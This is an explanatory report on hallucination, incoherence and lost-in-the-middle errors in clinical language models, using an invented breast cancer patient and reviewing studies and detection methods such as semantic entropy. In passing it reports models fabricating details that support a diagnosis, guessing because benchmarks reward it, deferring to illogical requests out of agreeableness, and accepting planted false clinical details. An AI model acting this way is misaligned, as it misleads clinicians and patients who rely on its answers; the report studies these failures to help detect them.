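# Hallucination, incoherence and lost-in-the-middle errors in clinical language models, and retrieval-based agents as a remedy

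## How language models answer clinical questions

A large language model generates text one piece at a time by predicting what comes next. Companies train these models on large collections of writing, including medical articles. Clinicians now use them to draft notes from recorded visits, summarise patients' histories and answer questions about treatment. The answers are fluent even when they are wrong. A model can make unsupported claims, contradict itself, or overlook a fact in the text it was given. One proposed remedy is to give the model search tools and have it select what to look up before it answers.

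### Tokens, context and attention

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word such as "heart" is usually one token, while a drug name such as "trastuzumab" is several. Clinical notes contain many drug names and abbreviations, so they have many more tokens than words. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the words and tokens in emergency patients' notes, and their counts work out to about 1.7 tokens per word.

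The context is all the text a model receives for one answer: instructions, the question, any documents that come with it, and the part of the answer already written. The context window is the maximum length of the context. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. In 2024 Patterson and colleagues reported a limit of 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model. Windows have since become several times larger. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists one million. Some models have much smaller windows. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested question answering on individual patients' records. The Poro-2 models in that test had a window of 8,192 tokens,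 and about half of the records were longer than that.

The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the context so far. Software then picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the context and runs the calculation again. Suppose the answer so far reads "Her most recent ejection fraction was", and the model gives "60" a probability of 0.7 and "40" a probability of 0.2. Whichever token the software picks influences the rest of the answer. The calculation ranks continuations by how likely they are as text, and no separate step checks them against the facts. When the choice is random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

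Attention is the mechanism that connects the next token to the text before it. For each new token, the model computes a relevance score *s* for every earlier token and turns the scores into weights:

weight of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The sum runs over all the earlier tokens, so the weights are positive and add up to one. The model takes a weighted average of the information at those positions and uses it to predict the next token. It repeats this averaging many times, in parallel and in successive layers, with different scores each time.

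Because the attention weights add up to one, a relevant passage tends to receive less weight as the context gets longer. For example, a token that scores 5 points above all the others, which are equal, receives about 13% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but about 0.15% among 100,000. When its weight is this small, a fact can be present in the context and still have little effect on the answer. Training can produce larger gaps between scores, so a model may still be able to use long inputs.

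### Two kinds of clinical question

Some clinical questions are about medical knowledge, such as which drug a guideline recommends for a given cancer, at what dose and with what risks. The answers are in published sources. Other questions are about one patient, such as whether she has had this drug before, why she stopped taking it and what her last heart scan found. Those answers are in her electronic health record (EHR), which stores her notes, test results, diagnoses and prescriptions.

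*MedBeads* (2026), a proposal for reorganising patient records, distinguishes general medical knowledge from the facts of a patient's case. A model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, may hold general medical knowledge, but a clinical answer depends on the observations, treatments and corrections that apply to one person at one time. The paper also points out that a model with only part of the record may still produce a coherent answer, which makes it hard for a reader to tell what came from the record and what the model filled in.

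Medical knowledge is difficult for language models partly because it changes. HER2 is a protein that some breast tumours carry in excess, and several drugs target it. On December 15, 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) approved one of these drugs, trastuzumab deruxtecan (T-DXd, brand name Enhertu), in combination with another, pertuzumab, as the initial treatment for HER2-positive breast cancer that has spread or that surgeons cannot remove. In the trial behind the approval, the median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died was 40.7 months on this combination and 26.9 months on THP, a taxane (a type of chemotherapy) with trastuzumab and pertuzumab. A model whose training data ended before that December has no information about the approval. OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, which is late enough to include the approval, but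 the FDA revised the T-DXd label again in May.

Treatment decisions usually require both published evidence and knowledge of the patient's circumstances and preferences. For this reason, *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) places personalised treatment recommendations above diagnosis, on the fourth of its five levels of medical reasoning. The levels range from recognising medical terms to managing a changing case.

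### How long records are, and why they disagree with themselves

In the abstract of *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, Basu (2026) writes that patient records now routinely exceed 100,000 tokens, but in the introduction writes only that a single record can exceed that length. The records in Basu's own test set average about 78,000 tokens. Patterson and colleagues measured every note available to emergency doctors at one US academic health system between 2006 and early 2023. In 2022, the median visit came with 359 earlier notes, or about 98,300 tokens. For patients then admitted to a general ward, the median was about 165,200 tokens. These counts leave out laboratory and radiology reports and anything from other hospitals, so the full records are longer.

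Many records are short, though. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) found a median of 4,285 words, or roughly 7,000 tokens, across nearly two million patients of Penn Medicine, a health system in Pennsylvania. Steinkamp and colleagues counted each patient once, over six years of notes, whereas Patterson and colleagues counted a chart at every emergency visit, which gave more weight to people who come often. Very long records belong mostly to older and sicker patients, whose treatment questions also tend to be harder.

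Most of these records now fit into the largest context windows, though that doesn't guarantee that a model will use them well. In the final thirteen months of Patterson and colleagues' data, fewer than 4% of emergency charts were longer than *War and Peace*. At the ratio above, the novel would be about 950,000 tokens, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra accepts as input.

The notes also repeat each other because of how hospital software organises them. Each encounter requires a new document, and each clinician writes a separate one. A doctor who wants an important fact to stay visible has to copy it into the latest note. Steinkamp and colleagues examined 104 million notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier text about the same patient. This figure excludes paraphrased repetition, because their method caught only word-for-word copies of ten words or more.

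*Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* describes how clinicians can paste text from an earlier note into a new one, including physical examination findings or symptoms that have since changed. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that copying can spread an error through a record until there are too many copies to correct. A recent note may therefore contain an old value, so a note's date is not a reliable way to tell which of two conflicting values is current.

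### Three ways to answer

A model can answer from memory, using only the question and what is stored in its parameters. This can work for questions of medical knowledge, but not for questions about a patient whose record the model has never received.

A second method puts the patient's whole record in the context along with the question. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) used a prompt with the patient's notes in chronological order, followed by the question and a request to answer in one short sentence.

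In the third method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program selects passages that look relevant and the model answers from them. The search can cover guidelines and drug labels as well as the patient's notes.

*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) describes retrieval as the generally accepted way to bring a patient's history into a clinical tool. It gives several reasons not to send the whole record: the record often exceeds the context window, fills the prompt with irrelevant material, and is slow and expensive to process. Larger windows have weakened the first reason. At Anthropic's listed price for Claude Fable 5.1, $10 per million input tokens, sending the median emergency chart from 2022 costs about a dollar per question, while sending 5,000 tokens of selected passages costs five cents. But retrieval adds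 a new source of error, because the model cannot use a passage that the search did not return. Researchers are still comparing the options. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) tests the full history, only its most recent part, and three forms of retrieval on the timelines of 100 patients, the longest of them about 74,000 tokens.

### An invented patient

In this invented case, a patient had surgery some years ago for HER2-positive breast cancer, followed by trastuzumab (Herceptin), an antibody that binds to HER2. Before treatment, her ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, was 60%. During treatment it fell to 40%, so her doctors stopped trastuzumab. Their note about this is now near the middle of her record. A later note still gives 60% because its author copied the heart findings from a note written before the decline.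 Her cancer has since returned and spread, and her oncologist asks which HER2-directed treatment suits her now.

The answer depends on which ejection fraction the model uses. At 60%, the combination the FDA approved in December 2025 is an obvious candidate, but at 40% she falls outside the evidence for it. According to the drug's label, FDA's *ENHERTU (fam-trastuzumab deruxtecan-nxki) for injection, for intravenous use* (2026), researchers have not studied T-DXd in patients who start with an ejection fraction below 50%. Doctors must stop the drug permanently if a repeat test during treatment confirms a value below 40%, so she would start at that limit.

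The reason for stopping trastuzumab also matters. FDA's *HERCEPTIN (trastuzumab) for injection, for intravenous use* calls for withholding the drug when the ejection fraction drops by 16 percentage points or more from its starting value, and hers dropped by 20. The label also cautions that nobody has studied the safety of resuming trastuzumab in patients whose hearts it has damaged. That complicates most of the alternatives, because they contain trastuzumab. THP does, and so do two of the other HER2-directed options covered in *Optimal Treatment for Metastatic HER2+ Breast Cancer* (2026), an interview with a breast cancer specialist: tucatinib with capecitabine and trastuzumab, and T-DM1, which is trastuzumab joined to a chemotherapy drug. These other options are used mainly for later lines of treatment.

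A good answer would report the fall to 40%, identify the 60% as an old value, and ask for a new heart scan before anyone chooses a drug. The Enhertu label requires that measurement before treatment in any case. The three failures would look like this:

- Hallucination, a claim that neither the supplied sources nor established fact supports: "Her ejection fraction recovered to 55% six weeks after the last dose," when no note records a recovery.
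- Incoherence, a contradiction within one answer or between answers to the same question: the answer rules out trastuzumab because of her heart and then recommends the tucatinib regimen, which contains it.
- A fact lost in the middle of the context: "With an ejection fraction of 60%, she can start T-DXd with pertuzumab," with no mention of the 40%.

The lost fact is probably the hardest of these errors to notice, because the 60% figure is in her record and an oncologist who checks the citation will find it there. A single answer also isn't enough to identify the cause of the error. The model may have made poor use of the earlier note because of its position, or it may have given the later note more weight.

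In a planner agent, the model decides which search tools to call, reads the results, and repeats until it answers. For this patient it might search the record for ejection fractions, find two values that disagree, search again for the scans they came from, and then look up the drug labels. In 2024 the developers of a breast cancer assistant presented such a design as a remedy for hallucination, incoherence and lost-in-the-middle errors. This is plausible because retrieved text can give each claim a source, a contradiction between two passages can prompt another search, and a fact is less likely to get lost in a few short passages. This report examines whether planner agents with search tools reduce these errors in practice.

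## Hallucination, or claims without support

The claim that the invented patient's ejection fraction recovered to 55% is a hallucination because neither her record nor established fact supports it. No guideline or trial could support it, since it concerns only her. The number is plausible and the sentence reads like any other, so an oncologist would have to check the record to find the error.

The definition applies to single claims, but a study may count errors by claim or by answer, and the choice makes a large difference to its published rate. If one of an answer's thirty claims lacks support, that is one error in thirty by the first method and one faulty answer by the second.

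### Errors against the world and errors against the text

Passerini, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making*, use a common division of hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness errors. Factuality hallucinations contradict facts about the world. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions or from the text supplied with the question. They are either intrinsic, contradicting that text, or extrinsic, adding something that the text neither confirms nor refutes.

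"The FDA has never approved T-DXd for breast cancer" is an error of general fact, which a reader can refute without the patient's record. "Her ejection fraction has never been below 60%" contradicts the note that gives 40%. The recovery to 55% is an addition. Additions are harder to check than contradictions because a reader has to establish that no passage in the record supports them, whereas one passage is enough to expose a contradiction.

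Papers don't use these labels consistently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) also call a contradiction of the prompt intrinsic, but they define an extrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the training data or external reality. Passerini and colleagues would therefore count a true addition as an extrinsic hallucination, while Kalai and colleagues wouldn't count it as a hallucination at all.

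Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. It is a narrower standard than the definition of hallucination, which also accepts established fact as support. Suppose a model receives only the patient's notes and adds that trastuzumab binds to HER2. If the notes don't mention this, the claim lowers the faithfulness score, but it isn't a hallucination because it is an established fact. Faithfulness also doesn't measure whether the retrieved text is correct. An answer that gives her ejection fraction as 60% is faithful to the later note, but the figure is wrong because that note repeats an old value.

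### Inferences and false citations

Clinicians routinely infer things that their notes do not state, but under a strict definition, such inferences are hallucinations when a model makes them. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, a model generated short clues from interview notes, and the researchers counted a clue as a hallucination if it contained information they could not verify in the notes. Hallucinations made up 301 of 997 clues from the Korean notes (30.2%) and 134 of 1,003 from English translations of the notes (13.4%). Some were mistakes, such as "grandmother" where the Korean note had "mother", and others were reasonable guesses, such as disturbed sleep in a patient with depression.

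*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which examined discharge instructions, has a more workable rule. It counts clinical information as a hallucination when the reference text neither contains nor entails it. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is. If a patient's notes record an ejection fraction of 60% and later 40%, they entail "Her ejection fraction fell by 20 percentage points", even if no note gives that figure. "She sleeps badly" doesn't follow from a diagnosis of depression. If the model presents it as a fact about the patient, it is a hallucination even if she later confirms it, because nothing in the text established it. The model could still suggest asking about her sleep, since depression often disturbs sleep.

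Some claims are neither clearly supported nor clearly unsupported. A patient who takes metformin very probably has diabetes, but doctors also prescribe the drug for other conditions. Two careful raters could disagree about whether "has diabetes" is a hallucination when the record lists only the drug, so any published hallucination rate depends partly on how much inference the raters allowed.

A true claim with a false citation is easier to handle as two claims. The claim that trastuzumab can damage the heart has ample support, but the claim that a particular article reported it has none if the article doesn't exist or is about something else. Stanford HAI's *Generating medical errors* separately measures how many of the web addresses in an answer work, how many statements are supported by at least one cited source, and how many answers have support for every statement. A link to a real page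 on the wrong subject counts as a working address, but the statement it accompanies may still lack support.

### Omission, outdated knowledge and wrong judgement

An omission is a relevant fact in the sources that is missing from the answer. Omissions need to be measured separately from hallucinations, because a model can avoid hallucinating by writing very little. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, Urquhart, Ryan and colleagues (2024) had three systems from 2023 summarise six intensive-care stays. GPT-4, used through its API, covered 41.5% of the events that doctors had listed as important, but its summaries contained four hallucinations, one of them a blood transfusion for low platelets. ChatGPT covered 19.2% and Llama 2 covered 16.5%, and neither hallucinated. Urquhart and colleagues attribute this partly to their summaries containing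 fewer factual statements that could be wrong.

Outdated knowledge is a separate problem from unsupported claims. A model trained before December 2025 might present THP as the standard initial treatment for the patient's cancer. That claim had good sources when the model learned it, and the remedy is a newer source. Some definitions of hallucination still include outdated knowledge. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, published in July 2026, divides medical hallucination into seven categories, which cover outdated facts, faulty reasoning, unsafe recommendations and failure to follow instructions. The same answers will score worse under that definition than under one limited to unsupported claims.

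A model may reach a wrong judgement even when every fact it states has support. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, classified the causes of wrong diagnoses. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model they tested, 54.7% of these errors came from misreading important clues and 39.1% from ignoring them. None came from missing medical knowledge, so more reference material would do little to prevent such errors.

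### The case for "confabulation"

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. A language model writing about a patient has not perceived anything, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience." Some clinicians therefore prefer "confabulation", in which a person with impaired memory fills a gap with an invented account without intending to deceive. The term fits the recovery to 55% rather well, because the model put a plausible statement where a fact was missing.

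The word also comes from a human disorder involving memory and belief, and it suits additions better than contradictions of a text the model has just received. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) found no consensus on the term or its working definition. Only five of the 21 sources in the review were empirical studies. The disagreement over the definition matters more than the one over the name, because it makes rates from different studies hard to compare.

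### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Disagreement between repeated answers can help detect a guess, but it doesn't explain why the model guessed when "I don't know" was available. Kalai and colleagues explain the guessing in two parts, one for each stage of training.

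In pretraining, a model learns to match the statistics of a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns that it can learn. Birthdays don't, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday has no way to work it out. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a result about error rates by comparing two tasks, writing a statement and judging whether a statement is valid. For the second task they use a test set made up half of valid statements and half of errors, and they count a statement as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They then prove that

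error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V| / |E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. For birthdays this ratio is small, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies around the threshold, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. So if a model can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones, it will also write false ones. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

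The size of the effect depends on how rare the facts are. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because facts seen only once indicate how many others the model has never seen. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes the same pattern as well established in experiments: the rarer a concept is in the training data, the more likely a model is to fabricate information about it. This problem affects rare diseases and new drugs. A patient's ejection fraction is an extreme case, because the model cannot derive it from a rule and has never seen it unless her record was in the training data.

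Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination is not inevitable, because a system could look up answers in a fixed database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Later training could in principle move a model towards that behaviour, but they argue that it often fails to because of how developers grade models.

Suppose two models take a test with 100 questions, and each can answer 60 of them reliably. For the other 40, Model A replies "I don't know". Model B guesses, and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. With one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", the scores depend on what a wrong answer costs:

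| Points lost per wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

Most tests use the rule in the top row, so Model B ranks higher although it made 30 false statements and Model A made none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. A developer who selects models by these scores will tend to select the ones that guess.

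Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). This score is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so guessing below the threshold loses points on average. A threshold of 0.75 gives the penalty of 3 in the bottom row. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, which doesn't match its own formula.) Model B's guesses are right a quarter of the time, so each one loses two points on average.

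Human raters can reinforce the habit. In a common form of later training, they compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the training rewards a plausible invention over an admission of ignorance. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this training also reduces some false statements, such as common misconceptions, so its overall effect is unclear. Their own case rests on theory and a survey of benchmarks, and they did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it hallucinates less.

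The argument also applies to models with search tools. A search that returns the right passage removes the need to guess. When it returns nothing useful, the model must again choose between guessing and admitting that it does not know, and its training may still favour guessing.

### What doctors found when they checked

Yang and colleagues gave seven models 67 difficult cases with gastrointestinal symptoms, taken from printed Chinese casebooks so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. Each model diagnosed each case four times, which produced 1,876 responses. Four physicians in two independent groups compared every response with the case record and marked any fabricated symptom, examination, medication or similar detail. They found hallucinations in 685 responses (36.5%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, with 57 of 268 responses (21.3%), and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest,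 with 168 of 268 (62.7%).

The case records averaged only 575 tokens, so these errors are unlikely to be explained by the records' length or by facts being missed in the middle of the text. The models often invented details that supported their proposed diagnosis. This is a serious problem for a doctor who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the conclusion.

Models that hallucinated more also tended to be less accurate, but within a single model's responses, hallucinations had little or no link to wrong diagnoses. A correct diagnosis could come with an invented test result, which checking only the final answer would miss.

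Writing a note from a consultation is a more constrained task, and hallucination rates look much lower. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to write 450 notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, under 18 combinations of prompt and workflow. Two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination.

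The doctors classed 84 of the 191 hallucinations as major, meaning that the error could change diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Fabrications were the most common type (82), followed by negations (56), which contradicted something said in the consultation. Omissions were more frequent, with 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences left out of the notes, but only 16.7% of them were major, compared with 44% of the hallucinations. An earlier test, *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, also found that most errors (86.3%) were omissions.

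In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, the workflow had a large effect on the number of major hallucinations. A structured prompt produced 4 in 25 notes, and a revised version produced 1. The number rose to 25 when the model first had to break the transcript into separate facts and then write the note from them. An extra step that looks like a safeguard can add errors, which is a risk when a planner agent adds many steps.

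Asgari and colleagues describe their best results as better than human note-taking, citing earlier research that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. The comparison is loose because their figures for the best workflows count only major errors, and the human figures come from a different study with its own counting method.

### Per sentence, per claim or per answer

It would be wrong to conclude from 36.5% and 1.47% that note-writing is 25 times safer than diagnosis. Yang and colleagues counted responses with at least one hallucination, while Asgari and colleagues counted sentences. The 450 notes averaged about 29 sentences each. If every faulty sentence had been in a different note, 42% of the notes would have contained a hallucination. If the faulty sentences were scattered at random, the expected share is

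1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%

The true share may be lower, because errors often cluster in a few notes. Doctors who sign whole notes need the rate per note, and a rate of 1.47% per sentence is still compatible with a rate per note close to the rate per response that Yang and colleagues found.

Counting by claim gives a third figure, since one sentence can contain several claims. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, used GPT-4o to split each nursing note into single claims and check them against a reference transcript. The researchers then classified whole notes under two thresholds. The strict one flagged a note if any claim lacked support, and the relaxed one flagged it only if fewer than 95% of its claims had support. For example, a note with 30 claims, one of them an invented drug dose, would have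 support for 96.7% of its claims, so it would fail the strict test and pass the relaxed one.

Other recent rates are hard to compare. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, from November 2025, found rates of 23 to 25% for four small models that summarised reports of stroke procedures. The most common error, almost 45% of the total, was giving the wrong side for a blood vessel. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, from July 2026, reported a mean rate of 33.6% for six models that recommended stroke treatment on their own, and 20.6% for the same models within a multi-agent system.

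### Planting a false detail

Another type of test puts the falsehood in the question. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 short clinical cases, each with one invented detail, and collected 5,400 outputs from six models. The inventions included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*. One model described the non-existent Helkand disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes malabsorption and diarrhoea. Each model accepted or elaborated on the false detail in between 50% and 82% of its outputs. A warning in the prompt reduced the mean rate from 66% to 44%.

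These figures cover two behaviours. A model that only repeats "serum neurostatin" is faithful to a false prompt, but one that explains what a high level means adds unsupported claims. Only the explanation is clearly a hallucination under the definition used here, though either could mislead a doctor.

Hallucination can also occur when a model has the relevant knowledge. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes research in which models overwhelmingly failed to challenge illogical medical requests despite having the information to do so. The researchers attributed this to excessive agreeableness and found that targeted training improved the responses.

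Few doctors will ask about an invented blood test, so the acceptance rates don't predict how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use. Accepting false details still matters because real records contain errors that nobody planted, like the outdated 60% in the invented patient's later note. A search tool can return that note as easily as the correct one, and a model that accepts whatever it receives will base its answer on the outdated figure.

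### What is known about newer models

*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026), the most recent of these measurements, shows how little a single overall hallucination rate can mean. Between May 26 and June 2, 2026, Allaf and Ozcan put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models without search tools: GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a bracket system that doesn't exist.

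Of the 500 responses, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination if every citation the researchers could not verify counts as one. The number falls to 371 (74.2%) if a citation counts only when completed database searches found no record of it. Only 65 responses (13.0%) contained an error that could change a treatment decision. The models' rates ranged from 73% to 100% on the broadest count and from 10% to 16% on the count of treatment-changing errors, where no difference between any two models was statistically reliable. A ranking by the broadest count would mostly have reflected how the models handle citations.

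Allaf and Ozcan chose the severity levels themselves, used automatic rules for most of the coding, and had two orthodontists judge the numerical claims. They present the benchmark as a stress test and caution against reading its results as rates for normal use.

The five models and those in the physician-graded studies by Yang and Asgari and their colleagues all predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so these studies cannot supply a hallucination rate for the models that clinicians can use in December 2026. Newer models do not always hallucinate less. In Yang and colleagues' test, Gemini 1.5 Pro diagnosed more accurately than its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, but had the highest hallucination rate of all seven models. *New model old risks* repeated the planted-detail test on GPT-5, which accepted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. Adding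 one instruction to the prompt cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, a much larger change than the difference between the two models.

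## Incoherence within and between answers

If an answer contradicts itself, a doctor can tell without checking any source that at least one of its statements is wrong. Other inconsistencies appear only when someone asks the same question again, which a busy doctor has little reason to do.

### Four forms in one patient

The invented patient, whose ejection fraction fell from 60% to 40% on trastuzumab, can illustrate four forms of incoherence:

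- Contradiction inside an answer: the answer rules out trastuzumab, then recommends a regimen that includes it.
- Different answers on repeated runs: one run recommends T-DXd with pertuzumab, and another run with the same record and question recommends a heart scan before any drug.
- Changes caused by wording or order: the model recommends the scan when the oncologist asks which treatment "suits" her, but T-DXd when the question is which treatment is "best". Moving her heart results below her pathology report has the same effect.
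- Reasoning that does not support its conclusion: "Her tumour is still HER2-positive and her kidneys work normally, so her heart can tolerate T-DXd." Both reasons may be true, but neither is about her heart.

Though not strictly a contradiction, an unsupported conclusion is a form of incoherence because the parts of the answer do not fit together, regardless of the facts about the patient.

Some differences between answers are harmless. Two runs that recommend the same scan in different words agree, and an answer should change when a new test result arrives. Reordering the input is a fair test of consistency only if it preserves the meaning, so dated notes have to keep their dates.

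### Coherent and wrong

Research on human judgement distinguishes coherence (whether claims fit together) from correspondence (whether they fit the facts). Polonioli (2025), in *Moving LLM evaluation forward*, applies this distinction to language models and points out that most benchmarks measure correspondence. Polonioli found no large-scale benchmark for coherence, which helps explain why there is little data on how often models contradict themselves within an answer.

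Contradictory answers can't both be right, so incoherence proves that there is an error somewhere, but coherence is only weak evidence that an answer is correct. A model that wrongly gives the patient's current ejection fraction as 60% in every run and under every wording is still consistent. Fabrication can even make an answer more coherent. Yang and colleagues found fabricated details, many of which supported the model's proposed diagnosis.

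Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, measured the consistency and accuracy of five small models. Each model answered 600 medical questions in five wordings, with random sampling switched off so that only the wording could change the answer. The consistency score is the share of the five answers that match the most common one, so A, B, B, B, A scores 0.6. Gemma 2 was the most consistent model, at 0.85 to 0.89 depending on the question set, but only 33.0% to 43.5% of its majority answers were correct. On 77 of 200 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it gave the same wrong answer all five times. Llama 3.2 was less consistent (0.77 to 0.81) but more accurate (49.0% to 65.0%).

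### Semantic entropy

Repeated answers are still useful for finding guesses, as the three different birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' test suggested. The difficulty is to measure disagreement in meaning and ignore differences in phrasing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do this in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times with random sampling on. They used ten answers.
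2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group.

Suppose the question is "What was her lowest recorded ejection fraction?" and, of ten answers, six give 40%, three give 60% and one gives 55%. Then

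*H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Other splits give other values:

| Ten answers | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All 40%, correct | 0 |
| All 60%, wrong | 0 |
| Six, three and one | 0.90 |
| Ten different values | 2.30 |

This version uses only counts, so it works when a model's probabilities aren't available. The original version weights each group of answers by the probabilities the model assigned to them, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly.

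Semantic entropy is meant to detect what the paper calls confabulation, an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Across six models and five sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.790, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that a randomly chosen incorrect answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one about 79% of the time. Entropy based on exact wording scored 0.691. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all now old, and they answered without any source text.

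The method's main limit, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can't detect an error the model repeats every time, as the two zeros in the table show. How much this matters depends on the model. In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (2026), making sampling more random disrupted HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's wrong answers more than its correct ones. Entropy is useful for a model like that, but much less useful for one like Gemma 2.

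Grouping answers by meaning is also hard. "40%" and "40%, in the third month of treatment" may land in different groups, because the shorter answer does not entail the longer one. Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen with a year and a full date. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) add that the groups can depend on the order in which the program compares the answers. Their alternative lets an answer belong partly to several groups.

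For clinical use, defining the groups in advance may be simpler. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) repeated each selected case 500 times and computed separate entropies for the exact diagnosis and its clinical category. Comparing the two helps distinguish a change of name from a change of diagnosis, though the researchers tried this on only two cases per task.

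### Asking the same clinical question again

Published consistency rates vary widely. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review from May 2026, cites a study of 362 breast cancer patients in which 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent when researchers repeated the query. It also cites a study of head and neck cancer in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. The studies used different patients and questions, so their results don't allow a fair comparison of the two models.

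Rankings of chatbots by consistency don't carry over from one topic to another. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, which covered bone stress injuries, ChatGPT was the most consistent of five chatbots, with a mean score of 2.56 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.22 for Gemini. In *A Multidimensional Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses*, which used 75 questions from hypertension guidelines, ChatGPT's answers varied more than Gemini's. Both studies appeared in autumn 2026.

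A strict definition of consistency, such as identical wording, mostly measures phrasing. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that repeated answers had the same wording only 11% to 26% of the time, while their similarity in meaning was 0.94 to 0.97 out of 1. The paper concludes that outright contradiction is not the main risk, but this may be too reassuring because similarity scores can miss contradictions. Li and Du warn that sentence embeddings, a common way of computing similarity, can score two statements on the same topic as similar even when they disagree on the facts. For example, "She can have T-DXd" and "She cannot have T-DXd" contradict each other but share nearly all their words.

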